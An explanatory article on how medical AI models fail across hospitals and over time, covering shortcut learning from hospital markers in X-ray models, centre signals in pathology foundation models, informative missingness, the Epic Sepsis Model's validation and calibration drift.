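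This model's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. It ranks the pair correctly if the patient with pneumonia comes from A and the other from B, which happens in (400/450) × (950/1,550) = 54.5% of pairs. In another 41.2% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and get the same score. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.545 + 0.412/2 = 0.75. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50.

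The model's estimates are right for the pooled patients as a group, since someone X-rayed at A does have a 40% chance of pneumonia. But doctors at A already know which hospital they work in, and the model doesn't help them tell which of their patients have pneumonia.

A real model is more likely to combine the marker with some signs of disease. Suppose a model achieves an AUROC of 0.75 within each hospital from the lungs alone, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust for that hospital's prevalence. If the evidence from the lungs follows normal distributions, the model's pooled AUROC rises to about 0.86, although it ranks patients within each hospital no better. At a new hospital where the marker is the same in every image, the AUROC would return to 0.75. If half the new images resembled A's and half B's, regardless of who was ill, it would drop to about 0.65.

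### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) published the best-known demonstration, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They trained the same kind of network separately on NIH data, Mount Sinai data and both combined, and kept the Indiana data for external validation. The table gives each model's AUROC on each test set.

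| Training data | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but within each hospital it did about as well as a model trained on that hospital alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by how common the disease was at their hospital scored 0.861 on the same test set.

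With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the model wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled data and 77% in the Indiana data.

Still, the pooled model had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana. Adding a second hospital inflated the internal score, but it may also have made the model somewhat better. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the confidence interval (0.745 to 0.885) is too wide to show whether it did. With so few cases, the single-hospital models could also have performed worse in Indiana, even though their small declines there were not statistically significant.

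Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal side markers were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. That figure somewhat overstates how widely the signal is spread, because each region in the network's last layer also draws on surrounding pixels.

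Training at one hospital does not avoid the problem. In a test set of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether every image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the make of the machine predicted pneumonia.

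To test whether the pneumonia model used the hospital signal, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Each set had 5% pneumonia overall, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. The third column below shows the AUROC that the hospital's identity alone would give, calculated as for hospitals A and B.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital identity alone | Model, pooled test | Model, Indiana |
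|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the model did equally well on their images and on Indiana's. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the model's score rose on pooled test images from the training hospitals and fell on Indiana's. The rise is hard to explain unless the model was using the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall is weaker evidence of this shortcut, partly because the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap. Also, in the most unequal sets, nearly all the examples of pneumonia came from one hospital, and a model that has seen less varied pneumonia might do worse in Indiana even without a shortcut.

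### COVID-19 and the markers on the image

In the first months of the pandemic, developers often took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. This is the two-hospital example with prevalences of 100% and 0%, so a model that recognises only the source gets a perfect AUROC. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to see what they had learned, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.

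DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets. One combined 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19 with 408 positive images, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The other was meant to be cleaner, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from the same region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same dataset, with AUROCs above 0.99. When the models were tested on each other's datasets, the AUROCs fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Collecting images from a single region had not prevented the drop, perhaps because the Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

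Simpler models might have been less prone to shortcuts, but their performance dropped just as much. Concept shift could also have caused the drop, because the papers' figures probably showed obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look clear. But the gap remained when the team relabelled the Spanish images to count only those with visible signs as positive.

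They then looked for the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output, often pointed to side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. These maps only suggest what matters to the model, so the team tested its response to edited images. In one test, they swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 patient's X-ray and a negative one. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The probability for the positive X-ray fell more than it did with any random patch but was still almost 99%, so the marker was one influence among several. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted probability.

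DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. About half of the performance above chance disappeared when models trained on the NIH images were tested on the Spanish ones. The researchers argue that shortcuts also explain part of the rest, because the datasets share some of them. Patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. External validation can't expose a shortcut that is also present in the external data. The evidence that shortcuts raised performance is stronger than the estimate of how much, since genuine signs of disease may also be harder to read in another hospital's images.

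DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had used these models widely, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington. Later datasets may also be better. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests a dataset by checking whether a detector for one property, such as sharpness, can separate positive from negative images. It reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A clean result covers only the properties tested, so it would not rule out a shortcut based on markers or posture.

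### Equal scores from different models

The marker-reading model for hospitals A and B had a pooled AUROC of 0.75. A model that ignored the marker and read only the lungs could have the same score on held-out images from A and B. At a third hospital, however, the lung-reading model could still score 0.75 while the marker-reading model dropped to 0.50. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of several very different models the developer ends up with.

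The choice may come down to chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models because one set of training instructions can produce a range of them. The team's published figures fit this account. Retrained copies performed almost the same on internal images, where the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.003 to 0.006, but differed noticeably on external ones, where it was 0.04 to 0.05.

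This evidence is only suggestive, because each copy also had newly drawn training and test images. Scores close to 1.0 also have little room to vary, so some of the contrast would appear anyway. A stricter test would hold the data fixed and change only the random starting point.

Testing models on outside data narrows the choice, but the average score can still favour the wrong one. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled as collapsed lung therefore show a drain, and a model may learn to spot the drain. An external test might include 100 patients with collapsed lungs, 80 with a drain and 20 not yet treated.

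| | Found, with drain (of 80) | Found, untreated (of 20) | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads the lung | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Model that mostly reads the drain | 78 | 6 | 84% |

The second model scores higher on the external data but misses most of the patients for whom an alarm would be useful. Testing at more hospitals wouldn't fix the comparison, because hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Like the gaps between demographic groups, the problem is visible only when results are broken down, in this case into treated and untreated patients.

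### How much radiology models lose elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested image-based diagnostic algorithms on external data. It gives a broader picture than the pneumonia and COVID-19 cases, which might be unusually bad because they were chosen after something had gone wrong. Of the 86 algorithms in the review, 70 (81%) performed worse on the external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%), on a scale where 1.0 is perfect.

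Chance alone would produce some declines, particularly because the external datasets were usually smaller than the development datasets, but it should produce about as many gains. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, fewer than 5% of the algorithms gained 0.05 or more, so a typical model does lose some performance on external data. Nearly half changed by less than 0.05 in either direction.

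A second review, in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, also found a drop. Across the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% reduction. Both reviews cover only studies that tested externally and published the result. Yu and colleagues list publication bias among their limitations, and if disappointing tests are less likely to be published, the true losses are larger.

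Neither review shows how many of these losses came from shortcuts. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. Some of the drop could come from case mix, which can lower a sound model's AUROC, and some from differences in how hospitals label disease. Mount Sinai's labels, for instance, included pneumonia whenever a radiologist raised it as a possibility, which helps explain the hospital's 34.2% pneumonia rate.

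Differences in equipment may also affect performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners or one imaging protocol lost an average of 0.05 AUROC when tested on images from another. Centres with different scanners may also see different patients, so the scanners alone may not explain the whole drop.

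### Pathology models in 2025 and 2026

Newer image models learn differently but can still have this problem. A pathology foundation model learns from huge numbers of microscope images of tissue, mostly without diagnostic labels. It turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers then train small models on the embeddings for particular tasks. Without labels, the foundation model can't learn to use differences in disease prevalence as a shortcut at this stage. But the images still contain whatever distinguishes one laboratory's slides from another's, and the embeddings can retain it.

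de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how much of it ten public models retain. They took 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and counted how many showed the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. Their robustness index is the ratio of the totals over all images:

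R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

If an average image had 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, R would be 0.75. A value above 1 means that biology shapes the embeddings more than the medical centre does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Newer versions did not always score higher. UNI2-h improved on UNI (0.93 against 0.88), but Phikon-v2 scored below the original Phikon (0.74 against 0.84). A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's embeddings correctly identified the medical centre for 99.3% of images and the cancer type for 83.0%.

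A larger evaluation by Kömen and colleagues, summarised in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), tested 20 models. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that PathoROB, the benchmark used to produce such scores, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, so the problem is not limited to the five centres in the earlier study. Standardising stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for centre differences did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

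Kömen and colleagues also provide the best evidence that more training data helps. Across their 20 models, the correlation between the amount of training data and robustness was 0.692. This correlation is strong, but models with more data may also be newer, use better training methods or draw on more hospitals, and comparing finished models cannot separate these factors. Variety and quantity could also have quite different effects, because a million more slides from the same laboratory would teach a model little about how other laboratories' slides look.

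The 2026 papers give less reason for optimism about scale. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) compared models on six collections of tissue images and concluded that more training data alone does not close the gap between institutions. General-purpose multimodal language models, without special pathology training, did better than the specialised models at matching similar tissue across institutions. The test used only one standard stain and measured similarity rather than diagnosis, so it does not show that a general model would be safer in a clinic. It does suggest that an embedding's robustness does not come from training on a vast number of slides.

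These results are compatible if more data reduces the centre signal without removing it. Developers evidently still consider the signal a problem. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* gave ten models, including Virchow2, extra training to weaken it. Many research groups would not notice the effect because they still test pathology models on images from a single institution, as *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) points out.

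### Whether a model uses the signal it contains

These results may show only that hospital information is present, not that a diagnostic model uses it. A classifier may ignore much of what an embedding contains, and a network trained to name the hospital is a different network from the one that diagnoses pneumonia. The experiment with engineered prevalences supports this objection. When both hospitals had 5% pneumonia, knowing the hospital didn't help predict the label, so training gave the model no reason to use it. The images still carried hospital traces, but the model did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as on the pooled test (0.739).

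A model can perform no worse at a new hospital even when the images there are detectably different. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested PathGen-CLIP, a vision-language model for pathology, on lymph-node images from five hospitals without further training. Three hospitals with the same scanner served as the reference, and two with other scanners served as new sites. Every statistical test distinguished both new sites from the reference. The AUROC for detecting tumours fell by about 0.25 at one new site but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, although by one measure of distance the second site's images differed from the reference about twice as much as the first site's.

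The failure at the first site was probably not a shortcut either. PathGen-CLIP had not been trained on data from any of these hospitals, and half the images at every site contained tumour, so the site could not have predicted the label. The model's probabilities clustered around 0.5, which suggests it could no longer distinguish tumour from normal tissue in unfamiliar-looking slides. A shortcut would more likely have produced confident errors. The two problems need different remedies, because rebalancing the training data can weaken a shortcut but won't enable a model to interpret stains missing from that data.

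So neither a drop in performance nor the fact that the hospital can be identified from an image is enough to establish that a model uses a shortcut. Experiments that change the suspected feature and leave the disease alone give much stronger evidence. Swapping a marker between two X-rays does this for a single image, and the COVID-19 study used random patches for comparison. Engineering the disease prevalence does it for a whole training set. Comparing the pooled AUROC with the AUROC inside each hospital gives weaker evidence but needs no new training or image editing, and a gap as large as the one between 0.931 and 0.805 is a clear warning.

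The most direct evidence that pathology models use the hospital's signature comes from an analysis of errors by de Jong and colleagues. They classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer type. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer images, so if the centre played no part, a fifth of those neighbours should have come from the image's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The model had placed images of different cancers close together because they came from the same centre, and this caused the mistakes.

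This shows only that one particular classifier, a vote among neighbours, uses information about the centre. That vote treats all the numbers in an embedding alike, whereas a classifier trained on labelled slides can learn to give little weight to the ones that encode the centre. Whether it does so depends on its training labels. A classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring the centre if every centre contributes the same mix of diagnoses. But if one centre supplies most of the cancers, as a specialist hospital might, knowing the centre helps the classifier predict the training labels, just as hospital A's marker did for the model that read it.

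## Changes in records and clinical practice, between hospitals and over time

A health record, like an X-ray, reflects the hospital that produced it. It contains a blood test result only if someone ordered the test, usually for a reason, so which tests were done, and when, reflects how worried the staff were. A model trained on records therefore learns the habits of staff as well as facts about patients. Those habits differ between hospitals and change over time, even when the patients don't. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) cites Finlayson and colleagues, who call distribution shift in medicine "the rule rather than the exception" because care, incentives and documentation keep changing.

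### What a missing test result means

Blood lactate levels often rise in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and staff measure lactate only in patients they are worried about. The hospital then adds lactate to its order set, the tests that staff request together for almost everyone.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
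| Patients with sepsis who have a lactate result | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Patients without sepsis who have a lactate result | 110 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Risk of sepsis if there is a result | 40 of 150 (27%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Risk of sepsis if the result is missing | 10 of 850 (1.2%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

Before the change, knowing only that a patient had a lactate result put their risk of sepsis at 27%. A model that used only this information would have an AUROC of 0.84. After the change, its AUROC would be 0.50, and it would predict about 241 cases of sepsis among patients who still have only 50. A real model would also use the lactate level, which means the same as before, but any weight it gave to the existence of a result would be wrong after this change, which is an example of concept shift.

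Developers often fill a gap in the record with a normal value. This does little harm when the value is missing because nobody was worried enough to order the test. But if the laboratory slows down, the value may be missing because a very ill patient's blood is still waiting for analysis, and assuming a normal result can then do a lot of harm.

Statisticians call this informative missingness. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested how well such information transfers between hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care data. One set used the measured values and their trends, and another also used how often and when staff took the measurements. Pike trained both sets on 7,762 patients from a single institution.

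| Test patients | AUROC, values and trends | AUROC, with timing and frequency added |
|---|---|---|
| 21,682 later patients, same institution | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| 43,878 patients, 204 other hospitals | 0.819 | 0.818 |

The timing of measurements improved predictions at the institution where the models were trained but gave no clear benefit elsewhere. When Pike weighted every hospital equally, adding timing made predictions slightly worse. The measured values and their trends transferred well to other hospitals.

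When Pike trained models on records from many hospitals, however, timing improved predictions both at hospitals left out of the training and at the original institution, even with a training set of only 7,762 patients. Pike infers that the variety of measurement practices in the training data may matter more than the number of patients, but the study could not separate the effect of this variety from that of other differences between the databases.

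The models that used timing were also more sensitive to losing recent measurements. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements reduced performance more than deleting the same number at random, and this difference was over four times as large for models that used timing as for those that didn't. All these effects were small when measured by AUROC. They may be larger outside intensive care, where staff measure patients less routinely and the decision to order a test is more informative.

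### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied case is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to a large share of US hospitals. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs from the record and converts the total into a risk. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics, which clinicians give once they suspect an infection.

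The model's training labels also depended on clinicians. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which is less useful than warning them before they do.

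Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published their external validation in 2021, covering 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). They used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

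According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than two thirds of the sepsis cases, and the AUROC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed. These patients, whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, made up 7% of all sepsis cases, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Whether that justifies the extra work depends on how much staff time each alert takes.

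The 2021 study changed both the definition of sepsis and the timing of the scores, so it could not show how much of Epic's higher figure came from clinicians' own actions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined timing more closely, using records of 77,000 adults at Michigan. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% using predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. These percentages appear to be AUROCs, which would make the last one barely better than chance.

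A model can score well over a whole hospital stay and still give no warning. For example, a model that raised the alarm whenever a doctor prescribed antibiotics for suspected sepsis would flag nearly every treated case by discharge, but it would flag none of them before the prescription.

The pattern that Kamran and colleagues found fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Patients developing sepsis also get sicker as the hours pass, so even a model that used only vital signs should do better later. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, is quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* as saying only that her team suspects the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion. This is more plausible because the model's inputs include antibiotics. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*,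 found a similar lack of warning in two county emergency departments. Across 145,885 visits, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its median lead time was 0 minutes.

Timing only partly explains the model's poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65, but almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. A nine-hospital study described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found worse performance at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which suggests that the mix of patients affects performance.

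Epic replied to the 2024 study that other organisations had tested the same model in different workflows and published benefits for patients. Epic (2021) had cited an independent study in which the system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A model with a low AUROC can still produce such benefits, because an alert that arrives when a doctor already half suspects sepsis may speed up treatment even if it adds little information.

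### The newer version of the sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals adjust it to their own past patients before using it. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ damage together with suspected infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems.

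| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, scores before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, scores before clinicians first responded | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

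The new version is clearly better than the first, whose AUROC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also seems to rely much less on clinicians' suspicion, since its AUROC falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the analysis is limited to scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture (second row of the table). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (April 2026) found a lower AUROC of 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

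Part of that gap may come from how studies count results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), the latest evaluation of the new version, points out that many studies give each patient a single result, such as one based on the highest score during the stay. Staff, however, have to respond to scores as they appear. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

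Local practice still affects the new version. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, even though each site had adjusted the model to its own data. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more false alarms or miss far more patients than it expected.

The last row of the table is a real example of informative missingness. In a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable unless the laboratory has returned a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how consistently they return one that quickly. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded those early scores, then excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Counting these patients as missed lowers the 60% sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Clinicians may well recognise many of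 them without the model, since they are already very ill when they arrive.

By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Studies of the original therefore still matter, but their results shouldn't be applied to the new version.

### Calibration drift in four unchanged systems

A model can also become less accurate at a hospital where it is already in use. Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained them or changed their inputs or thresholds during that time. The table compares their results in validation, in the first six months of use, and in the period after that.

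| System | AUROC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcome risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

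The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. It is the slope of a line fitted to relate the log-odds of the predictions to the outcomes, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With system A's later slope of 0.71, if two patients' predicted odds differ by a factor of 10, their actual odds differ by a factor of only about 5 (10^0.71).

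In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened within six months while the AUROC barely moved, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. It is less clear which measure worsened first in system C, whose AUROC hardly changed. System D doesn't fit the pattern, since its AUROC fell early and had the largest overall drop. The two measures have different scales, so a drop of 0.13 in calibration slope is not necessarily more serious than a drop of 0.03 in AUROC.

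Kopanitsa then compared monthly calibration with changes in workflow and the patient population. The workflow indicators included the share of inputs missing when the model ran, delays in the data and changes in which inputs were available. Missing inputs had the most consistent association with poorer calibration, with standardised coefficients from −0.21 to −0.42 across the four systems. The coefficients for demographics ranged from −0.03 to −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. A change in prevalence had a modest association, and only in systems A and B. In those two systems, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed.

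At this organisation, the loss of calibration tracked changes in workflow more closely than changes in population. But the population hardly changed (the outcome rate in system A, for example, stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%), so these results are weaker evidence about which matters more in general. Population changes might matter more at a hospital that opened a cancer centre or went through an epidemic.

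The design also can't establish what caused the drift. Missing data and miscalibration both increased over time, and two quantities that rise together will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Kopanitsa found that the workflow changes often came before the miscalibration, which is some evidence that they caused it, but new software could have caused the workflow changes first and the miscalibration later. The four systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what changed on the wards, and all belong to the same organisation.

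### Two German hospitals with stable AUROCs

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) seems to contradict these results. It tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital (189,775 cases) and a specialised heart and diabetes centre (180,976 cases). The researchers trained a separate model for each condition and hospital on earlier years, then tested it year by year up to 2021. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any of the six models. A lack of data doesn't explain this, because each model's yearly AUROCs stayed within about 0.014 of each other, whereas three of Kopanitsa's systems declined by 0.04 to 0.07.

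Calibration did shift for sepsis and delirium at hospital M, and slightly for sepsis at hospital H. At hospital M, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years. Even if every patient with sepsis had triggered an alert, the share of alerts that were correct would have fallen from 14% to 10%. The researchers link the rise to records containing more observations each year, but records at hospital H also grew while its alert rates stayed flat.

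The researchers also compared the models' net benefit, which weighs true alarms against false ones, and found no significant change over the years. They concluded that the calibration shifts did not affect clinical usefulness. Dedalus, the company behind the models, employed several of them.

Both studies found calibration changes that the AUROC did not reflect, but their results differ mainly on whether the AUROC itself declines. The most likely reason is that the researchers gave their models different data. Kopanitsa used each record as it stood when the system made its prediction, including any gaps and delays. The German researchers used the record as it stood at the end of the stay, after late results had arrived and staff had filled in their forms. Such records would omit much of the disruption that accompanied the drift in Kopanitsa's systems.

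The German models may also have been more robust. Their developers removed inputs that usually appear only after a clinician suspects the condition, as well as tests that staff order only for high-risk patients. They also trained the models on deliberately incomplete records, which should make missing inputs less disruptive. The later data were used only for a retrospective test, so the models' alerts could not have changed the outcomes.

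There is some evidence that live use does not explain the difference. The same group had earlier run its models in live clinical workflows, where the average AUROC at discharge was 94.2%, compared with 94.8% on retrospective data. But that comparison also used predictions from the end of the stay. A better test would run one model on the same patients' records as they stood at the time and as they stood at discharge, which neither study did.

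### Diagnostic codes that mean different things

Hospital staff also record the outcomes that researchers use to judge a model. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 older patients, and 100 at each have dementia. Specialists at the first hospital record a dementia code for 80 of them, while staff at the second, which is busier, record it for 40. A model trained on the first hospital's codes will predict about 80 cases at the second and appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. Its total is closer to the true 100 than the second hospital's count is, so recalibrating the model to that hospital's records would make it less accurate.

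Diagnostic coding varies from place to place. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) reports on US Medicare hospital claims from more than 3,000 counties between 2016 and 2018. In every state, more than 75% of hospital stays with dementia carried a non-specific dementia code. Patients whose records first named Alzheimer's disease often had only "unspecified dementia" in later stays, although Alzheimer's doesn't go away. Counties with more rural residents, more Medicaid patients, or more Black or Hispanic patients with dementia differed more from the national coding pattern.

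The claims contain no independent diagnosis, so they show that coding differs but not how often the codes are wrong. They also don't show how much a model's performance drops when it moves between such places. The group proposes adjusting predictions for the quality of each patient's codes, but has tested this only on synthetic records.

Coding can change within a hospital too. Across all the years in the German data, hospital H recorded delirium in 1.15% of cases, but in 2019 the figure was 3.25%. The increase coincided with a campaign to recognise delirium better, so it was probably due largely to more diagnoses rather than more delirium. The researchers left out the years before 2017 for this reason.

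Labels may also explain which of the German models drifted. The sepsis and delirium models, whose calibration shifted, used labels from discharge codes, while the kidney-injury model, which stayed calibrated, used labels from a fixed rule applied to laboratory values. Kidney injury was also more common, so the researchers tested whether that explained the difference by reducing the number of cases or the incidence, and the model's calibration still didn't shift. They regard the difference in labelling as a hypothesis. If it is right, some of the apparent decline in model performance comes from changes in what hospitals record.

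### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A model in use can also change the data later used to evaluate it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating. Doctors treat them early, which halves the risk, and 20 deteriorate instead of 40. The model now seems to overestimate risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates it to predict 20%, and doctors act only on risks above 30%, the next 100 such patients get no early treatment and 40 deteriorate.

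This kind of feedback might account for some of the drift that Kopanitsa observed. If high scores lead to effective treatment, the patients with the highest predicted risks will do better than predicted, and the calibration slope will fall below 1. The slope fell most in systems A and B, which used an escalation list and real-time alerts to prompt staff to act. Systems C and D displayed their results without interrupting anyone. However, A and B also relied most on inputs that change from hour to hour, so changes in workflow could explain their larger drop equally well. Their outcome rates also barely changed, which is evidence against a large treatment effect.

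Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, that patient then meets the definition of sepsis, and the alert is counted as correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tests or treats is not counted as a case, so missing that patient does not lower the model's measured performance.

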